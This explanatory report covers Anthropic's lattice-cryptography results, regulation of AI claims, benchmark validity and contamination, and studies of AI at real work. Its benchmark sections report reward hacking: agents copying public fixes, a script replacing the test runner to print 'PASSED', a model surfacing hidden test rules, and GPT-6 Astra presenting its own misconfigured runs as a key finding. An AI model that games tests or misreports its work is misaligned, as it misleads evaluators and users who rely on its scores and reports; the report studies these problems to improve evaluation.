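The main paper proves that a quantum computer could solve certain structured-lattice problems in far fewer steps than previously known, provided that the lattice is large enough in a particular sense. The size of such a lattice depends on the degree n, which is the size of each block, and the rank k, which is the number of blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that for any fixed k, the running time is n<sup>O(log n)</sup>, or quasi-polynomial. If we ignore the constants, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 raises n<sup>log<sub>2</sub> n</sup> from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>100</sup>, while the exponential 2<sup>n</sup> grows from 2<sup>256</sup>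 to 2<sup>1024</sup>.

The constants can't be ignored for the actual standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k to increase security. The new algorithm slows down very steeply as k rises, so its advantage appears in systems with larger n, which the standards don't use.

The other three papers received much less attention, although they strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better attack on unstructured lattices even using a quantum computer.

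### From a proof to "broken encryption"

Rumours started before the papers came out. The Guardian reported that AI companies were withholding findings that could upend internet security, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a coded fingerprint of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then worked out the title by having AI models guess until one guess matched the fingerprint.

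After publication, the Wall Street Journal wrote of a "crack in quantum-proof encryption standards", in a story linked from Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The headline of Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) put the stronger claim as a question. "Crack" is defensible, because the proof reveals a weakness in the mathematics, but someone could easily conclude that a criminal might now read their messages. The attack doesn't make that possible, because at the sizes people use it needs no less computation than existing attacks, and more than any machine that somebody owns could perform. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, states that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

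The most careful assessment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, several of whom had seen the drafts. It concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the new attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations.

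CIRG therefore advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because delay would keep them on older systems for longer, and a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources. A manager who read "crack" and cancelled the move would make the company's data less safe. CIRG also recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining systems based on different mathematics, and designing software so that engineers can quickly replace any one of them. NIST has already picked a back-up standard, HQC, which uses different mathematics.

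On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It too told organisations to speed up the move to those standards.

CIRG regards Anthropic's failure to find attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on the effort put into the attacks, since a thousand serious attempts would be reassuring but one quick attempt would mean almost nothing. The panel therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each. AGMAI wants very similar reports from companies that publish proofs.

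### What remains a forecast

CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect the attack to improve soon. Aaronson points out that its importance for real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources needed to raise k. Nobody has shown whether this is possible.

A large improvement to the attack could still make no practical difference. NIST intends the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as a common cipher with 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys. The attack would have to become more than 10<sup>260</sup> times faster to go from 2<sup>1000</sup> operations to 2<sup>128</sup>, which would still be too many to carry out. Small refinements won't produce that speedup, though a new idea might.

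According to Otto, Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. CIRG makes a weaker claim, leaving open whether improvements will make real systems easier to break. CIRG's claim is the better one to rely on, because a proof that an attack exists does not rule out a better attack, and Anthropic has an interest in reassuring people about a result it announced.

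### The findings that nobody outside can assess

Two days after the lattice papers, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), issued a joint statement saying that AI companies had told the government about new discoveries that affect the security of some encryption already in use. It added that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) says it was unclear whether the statement referred to Anthropic's papers, but notes that the NSA wrote of several companies and left its guidance on lattice standards unchanged. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) treats the unpublished findings as a separate matter and observes that NIST's stated confidence seems to cover only the published work.

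The papers on lattices are public, and cryptographers have estimated how much computation the attack would need. For the unpublished findings, there is no named algorithm, proof or estimate of the computation required. People who may have inside knowledge have given conflicting signals. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said the company had been briefed, called the matter serious, while a former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the advice. Several commentators have guessed which systems are affected.

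The secrecy may well be justified, because publishing a working attack before people can replace the encryption would put them at risk. Officials' statements are some evidence that the discoveries are real, but they aren't enough to judge how capable the AI systems are. The confirmed flaw in structured lattices is no evidence that the rumours about other kinds of encryption are true.

### What regulators can do

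In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a company can break the rules even if its claim later turns out to be true.

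In 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance, and the underlying model was effective only on academic writing. The company had, in effect, extended a claim from one kind of text to all kinds. The settlement forbids it to advertise the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence. The FTC could apply the same reasoning to a seller of legal research tools who promised "no hallucinations" without testing the output.

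Rules against misleading advertising are harder to apply to announcements about mathematics. When OpenAI published its October papers, customers could not buy the model that wrote them, so it would be difficult to show that a misleading sentence had affected a purchase. The case would be stronger against a company that used ten selected successes to sell a research assistant without disclosing thousands of failures. Investors also have some protection. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

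American courts are also reluctant to punish scientific conclusions. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court considered a journal article that favoured one company's drug for premature babies over a competitor's. It ruled that conclusions on a disputed scientific question are not false advertising if the article describes its data and methods accurately and the data are not fraudulent. Under this reasoning, a company that published the full set of problems its system attempted and then drew an optimistic conclusion would probably be safe, but one that misstated the number of attempts would have a much weaker defence.

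The FTC's most useful power may be to compel a company to hand over documents during an investigation. These could include the logs of failed runs, which AGMAI can only ask for. But investigations take months, and public criticism is usually much faster. Kevin Weil deleted his post about the Erdős problems after mathematicians objected, without a regulator's involvement.

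## What a benchmark score shows about ability

Most claims about AI ability rest on benchmark scores rather than on logs of failed runs, which would show how often a system solves the problems it receives. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. When a company reports that its model scored 80% on a coding benchmark, it is describing the model's performance on those tasks. Readers usually want to know whether the model can write software, and they have to infer that from the score. The inference can be wrong even if the company reported the score honestly.

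### What an average assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that inferring ability from a benchmark score requires a stated theory of capability, an account of what it is to be good at the task and how that produces right answers. Most evaluators rely on such a theory without saying so. When they report average accuracy, they are using classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Under this theory, the error averages out to zero and is unrelated to ability, and every question counts equally.

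Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school tests, treats ability as a hidden quantity that sets the chance of a right answer to each question. In a simple version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>). A model that gets 80% of its questions right then has an ability about 1.4 above their difficulty. The same average score of 80% therefore indicates an ability of about 1.4 if the questions have difficulty 0, and about 3.4 if they have difficulty 2.

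Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight sets of short questions. One model was equally accurate at deciding whether words belong to a category and at spotting sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability for sarcasm because those questions were easier. Another approach lists the skills that each task requires and estimates each skill separately. With one such list, poor results at recommending films lowered the estimates of the models' social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson used a list that also included world knowledge, the estimates of social reasoning from the same answers rose markedly, because ignorance of films could now explain the mistakes.

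The assumption that errors are random is also doubtful. Random errors cancel out over many questions, but a model that misreads a certain style of phrasing will misread it every time, and benchmark writers tend to stick to one style. Jo and Wilson put each question to the models in 20 different wordings. Rewording changed a model's accuracy on a task by up to 15 points, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. On questions about causation, two models beat larger models from the same family with the original wording but fell behind them with the rewordings. GPT-4.1's accuracy shifted less, by up to about 8 points on one task and somewhat more on another. All of these models are weak by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different for the best systems of late 2026.

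### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures the abstract quality it is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

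Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way at 95% confidence, so if another system scores 83%, the difference may well be due to chance. The review excluded tests that companies had published without peer review, and it doesn't cover the agent benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, so current practice may be better or worse.

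Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% chose at least some questions because they were easy to get. Questions chosen for convenience can differ in important ways from the problems they are meant to represent. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students aren't allowed calculators. A high score would therefore not predict how well a model does on problems with harder arithmetic.

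Coding tests have a similar bias. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for benchmark questions and found many on Python but far fewer on Go, another common programming language. A firm that uses Go could choose the wrong model by trusting a general "programming" score. They also found that the top models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom at completing a passage on the same subject.

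Two tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of "knowledge" agreed with tests of "reasoning" about as well as the reasoning tests agreed with each other. Knowledge and reasoning could still be separate abilities that rise together, perhaps because larger models are better at both. But when a company reports a gain on a reasoning benchmark, it has not shown that its model reasons better, because the model may just know more.

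In one analysis, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. They also examined BBQ, often the only test of social bias that companies report for a new model. In a typical item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

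### Contamination

A score can also be too high because the model saw the questions, and perhaps the answers, during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this directly in four base models, which are models without the later training that turns them into assistants. Each model was given a few solved examples and one test question, then left to keep writing. After answering a programming question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the test and their official solutions, none of which were in the prompt. The problems were in the original order, and the text even repeated a spelling mistake from the original.

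Marking every recited question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. Another of the four, Hy3-preview-Base, lost only 1.3 points.

The adjusted score is too low as an estimate of ability, because ERNIE might have answered some of the recited questions correctly even if it had never seen them. The last column shows its success rate on the questions it did not recite, which is the adjusted score divided by those questions' share of the total.

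| Test | Original score | Share of questions recited | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Success on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 100.0% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 98.6% | 85.4% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.2% | 80.1% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it did not recite. It may have the ability and have gained little from the leak, or its training data may have included the remaining questions too, since the method catches only word-for-word recitation. Finding out which is true would require testing it on new questions of similar difficulty.

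Finished agents show signs of the same problem. One task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the permitted ranges of all four voices, which appear in the hidden tests but not in the task. When solving tasks normally, the model mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 out of 63, compared with 1 out of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. On a different set of 89 coding tasks, it solved 83.8% of the originals but 68.0% after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. Some of that drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder.

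### Shortcuts

An agent with internet access can look up an answer it never learned. Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are public. Jain, who works for Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, audited successful runs by the model Opus 4.8 Max on one such benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of these runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

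A model that copies a fix may also be able to write one. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that another leading model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. Copying had therefore inflated its score by 114 tasks, or about 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

Whether looking up the fix counts as cheating depends on what the score is claimed to show. Programmers search for existing fixes all the time, and a customer who wants a known bug repaired has no reason to object. But nobody may have fixed the customer's next bug, and a score earned by copying is no evidence that the system could fix it.

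Other shortcuts produce nothing useful to anyone. The original set-up for SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests on the virtual machine the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without changing the faulty code, by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that printed "PASSED". They now apply each agent's changes to a clean copy before testing.

### Tests that reject correct work

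SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI writes software. It has 500 tasks from open-source projects, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that all are in Python. For each task, the model receives a problem report and the code as it stood before the fix. It then changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the project.

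In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark it had created. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

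- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that the description left open. One test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. In one case the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, and the task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
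- The other seven had various faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for being hard to pass, so the 59.4% flaw rate among them does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. The other 362 may also have flaws. Models usually passed those tasks, so the most likely flaw is tests that accept incomplete work.

These flaws mostly make models look worse than they are. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82 tasks, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best models' scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. AI progress may have appeared to slow because models were approaching the highest score the test allowed.

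Contamination had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. The tests for one of these tasks require an option called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI also found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a task and its official fix when given only the task's ID number. The reported scores therefore contained errors in both directions, and we don't know how far they cancel out.

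OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least one task in ten is both broken and passed by the top-scoring model. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak. Dan and colleagues examined one such task, which was to add a cache, a store that keeps data for quick reuse. A cache that stored and returned nothing would have passed the tests.

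### When the best systems all score near 100%

Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. For each instruction they rewrote, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. On the remaining 642 tasks, with internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%. Both are newer than the models that had reached 80.3%, so the repairs account for only part of the rise.

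Those two scores correspond to four and six failures out of 642 tasks. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, so the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer show which of the two models is better. A saturated benchmark can still compare weaker systems, and a harder selection of tasks may reveal differences that the full set doesn't show. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9% on the full set, only 4.5 points behind Opus 5, but on 51 especially hard tasks it scored 58.8% while Opus 5 scored 98.0%.

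A score near 100% is also easy to misread as a sign of mastery of the whole subject. Opus 5 can fix nearly all the bugs and add nearly all the features in this collection, which comes from 11 projects. But every task comes with written requirements, so the score is no evidence that Opus 5 can decide what a program should do.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

A low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than inability. Rewording the questions changed scores in Jo and Wilson's tests, blocking access to GitHub changed them on SWE-Bench Pro, and the choice of harness mattered in First Proof. The number of attempts matters too. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which repeated trials showed that a model could do certain tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any one attempt, so a single run would probably have recorded failure.

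The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests every model with the same simple harness instead of the one its developer provides. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate what each model can do with its developer's harness. A safety official who needs to know the most a model could do should prefer the developer's harness or a stronger one. A better harness does not always help much, though. Dan and colleagues found that for models anyone can download, changing the harness affected cost more than it affected accuracy.

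A low score is good evidence of inability only when people with an incentive to raise it have tried several set-ups and failed.

### Comparisons with people

A human baseline is the score people get on the same test. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed had one. To judge a claim that AI is "above human level", readers need to know who those people were, how many took part, and what time, tools, instructions and pay they received. A model that can search a legal database should be compared with lawyers who can search it too. If the claim is about experts, the people tested should be experts who had enough time and a reason to try hard.

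In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft each announced a system that had beaten people at SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, and news reports said that computers could now read better than humans. The systems scored 82.4% and 82.7%, against 82.3% for people. The people were online workers who marked the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answered each question. They earned about $9 an hour, and the suggested pace was five questions in two minutes.

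The human score measured how often one worker marked exactly the same words as another. Someone who marked "monsoon trough" when the others had marked "movement of the monsoon trough" got no credit, despite having understood the paragraph. On a second measure, which gave partial credit for overlapping words, people were still ahead by more than two points. Google's BERT overtook them on both measures later that year, but it had outscored hurried workers at marking phrases, which showed little about how well it could read a novel or a contract.

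Unfair comparisons can also favour people, as when researchers trained their human subjects on nested sentences and gave language models no examples.

### The sceptical case

Because scores can mislead in so many ways, someone might reasonably discount all benchmark evidence for machine intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) do so in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, as part of their argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is mathematically impossible.

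Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on how machine learning works. Training adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a sample of data. In theory, it will also make few errors on new data, but this is guaranteed only if the new data come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as they did in the sample. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a fixed distribution. They call such systems non-ergodic, which means that you cannot tell from an average over many cases what will happen in a single case over time.

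Advice based only on an average can be terrible, as it would be for a gamble that multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply your money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 50 wins and 50 losses, you would have about half a per cent of what you started with, even though the expected value had grown more than a hundredfold.

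Landgrebe and Smith argue that a benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so even a perfect score can't show that a model will cope when circumstances change. The score shows even less when the model has already seen the test data, a problem known as contamination. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, goes further and argues that researchers come to define an ability as whatever their benchmark rewards, and then have no way to notice what is missing.

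The criticisms of benchmarks are largely right, and audits of coding tests support them, but the sceptics' example is now weaker evidence. Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro when it came out, though they grant that the newer tasks were harder. Models have since reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 99.4% on the repaired version. This rise does not fully refute the sceptics, because the fixes are public and models may have memorised them in training, which blocking internet access during the test does not undo.

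Mathematics provides a cleaner test. When OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, it could not have memorised or looked up a disproof, because none existed. Lean checked the proof of the Navier–Stokes result and specialists could read the statement, so the result did not depend on an answer key that might have been wrong. The organisers of First Proof kept their answers encrypted, and the best system still solved nine out of ten problems. None of the flaws in benchmarks can explain these successes. Landgrebe and Smith predict that on properly fresh tests, machines will fail with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", but a new proof is such a sequence, even if many of its ingredients are familiar.

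Their general argument also has a gap, because the lack of a theoretical guarantee that a model will do well on unfamiliar data doesn't mean it will do badly. They claim that a computer can reproduce what people do only if somebody has an adequate mathematical model of the human organism, but the systems that proved new theorems contained no such model.

Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that mathematics has fixed rules and that their thesis is about open-ended situations, such as a conversation or a changing business. The proofs do not refute that thesis. Proofs of open problems are also an unrepresentative sample of intellectual work, and a model that can produce them may still be poor at tasks with vague goals. But bad benchmarks are not evidence of impossibility either, as the sceptics acknowledge. They write that the failure of SWE-bench Verified "does not show that capability is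 absent", and in a footnote they call language models very effective at software engineering when people review the output carefully.

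## Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

A test result has external validity if it also holds in ordinary use. To investigate this at Epoch AI, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the output by the standards for employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

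Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates basic charting in its daily work. For the other tasks, a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

### How a job differs from a test

A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, while a request at work often relies on things that colleagues already know. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied many examples of Epoch's style, the result had too much information in it. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request.

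People at work can also ask what a request means. OpenAI notes that many coding benchmarks use bug reports from open-source projects, where the reports often led to long discussions. A benchmark leaves out the discussion, so the model has to guess what the report means. This can make a model look less capable than it would be in a job where somebody answered its questions.

Early mistakes can do more damage in long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in about 61% of cases. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it finishes with none left uncorrected in about 78% of cases. But Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on tokens, the pieces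 of text they produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Mistakes matter more at work than in a test, since one wrong payment can cost a firm more than an AI tool saved all year. Firms therefore have people review the output, and the time this takes determines whether the tool is worth using. Suppose a memo takes 60 minutes to write without AI, reading an AI draft takes 15, and the writer starts from scratch if the draft is bad. The tool saves time only if more than a quarter of its drafts are acceptable. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, that share rises to more than three-quarters.

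Benchmarks do not cover most of the tasks people do at work. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor compares 29 benchmarks with an official list of American workers' tasks and reports that they cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Mercor supplies AI developers with training and test data, so it has an interest in finding gaps. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, where 29 of 36 occupations have at least one covered task, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. AI may do some of the other 95% of tasks very well, but benchmark scores are not evidence that it does.

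### How much faster programmers work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on whether AI speeds up real work. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers described 246 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and METR could not have separated the effect of AI from the differences between the tasks.

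Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. AI actually increased the time per task by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The slowdown applied to expert programmers working on code they knew well, mostly with the editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial provides no evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, and those models are now long out of date. But it is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them, since these programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

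People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work remain high. In a survey published in May 2026, the median estimate was that AI tripled respondents' speed (METR, 2026). Their estimates of its effect on the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, collecting data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so both include no effect.

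METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

An experiment can miss a large effect if participants hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the experiment finds no effect.

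METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR still thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, and the second experiment does not provide a reliable figure to replace it.

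A newer design gives everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all spent up to eight hours making the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The study compared two models on a single task and did not measure how fast people would have been without any AI.

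*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and faster progress on them may not mean equally fast progress on messier work.

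### From passing tests to finished software

Writing code quickly is of little use if the code isn't accepted. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official version. For a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to review 296 AI-written changes, or patches, as they normally would. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

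To measure that inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

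Many of the rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke different parts of the program, and some passed the tests without fixing the reported problem.

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions, whereas METR found only one issue out of 27 where maintainers would have accepted a patch that had failed the tests. These findings are compatible because OpenAI examined tasks its model kept failing and looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR had maintainers judge patches that had actually failed.

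The models in METR's study had one attempt each, while a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems, so METR does not conclude that AI is incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap for today's models is unknown.

Even code that is good enough to use has to wait for someone to approve it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that had already adopted AI coding tools with those that adopted them later or never. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise by a statistically significant amount,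 and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

Chen and Stratton trace this to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. If a team can review 100 changes a week and its programmers start submitting 123, the extra 23 must wait. If each review also takes longer, the team will finish fewer than 100.

The comparison is valid only if the early adopters would otherwise have developed much like the rest. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible, because the time a firm takes to approve new software depends on things like legal and security checks, which have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. Firms may learn to review faster, perhaps with AI, so the bottleneck of early 2026 may not be permanent.

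### Single documents and whole projects

Two benchmarks try to measure how well AI does professional work well beyond software, and their results differ so much that a reader could cite them for opposite conclusions. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

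The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 complete freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Its creators bought most of the projects from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer needed and the finished product. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

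| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | A single work product, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides | Everything the client ordered, often including 3D models, video or audio |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| What counts as success | Experts judge the work as good as the professional's, or better | Evaluators judge the work as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client |
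| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, 2025) |
| Later result | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so the choice of models does not explain the gap. The pass marks are also similar, since the AI's work passes on both benchmarks if it is at least as good as a professional's.

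The length of a project doesn't seem to explain why models fail at it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models do no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer. They can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

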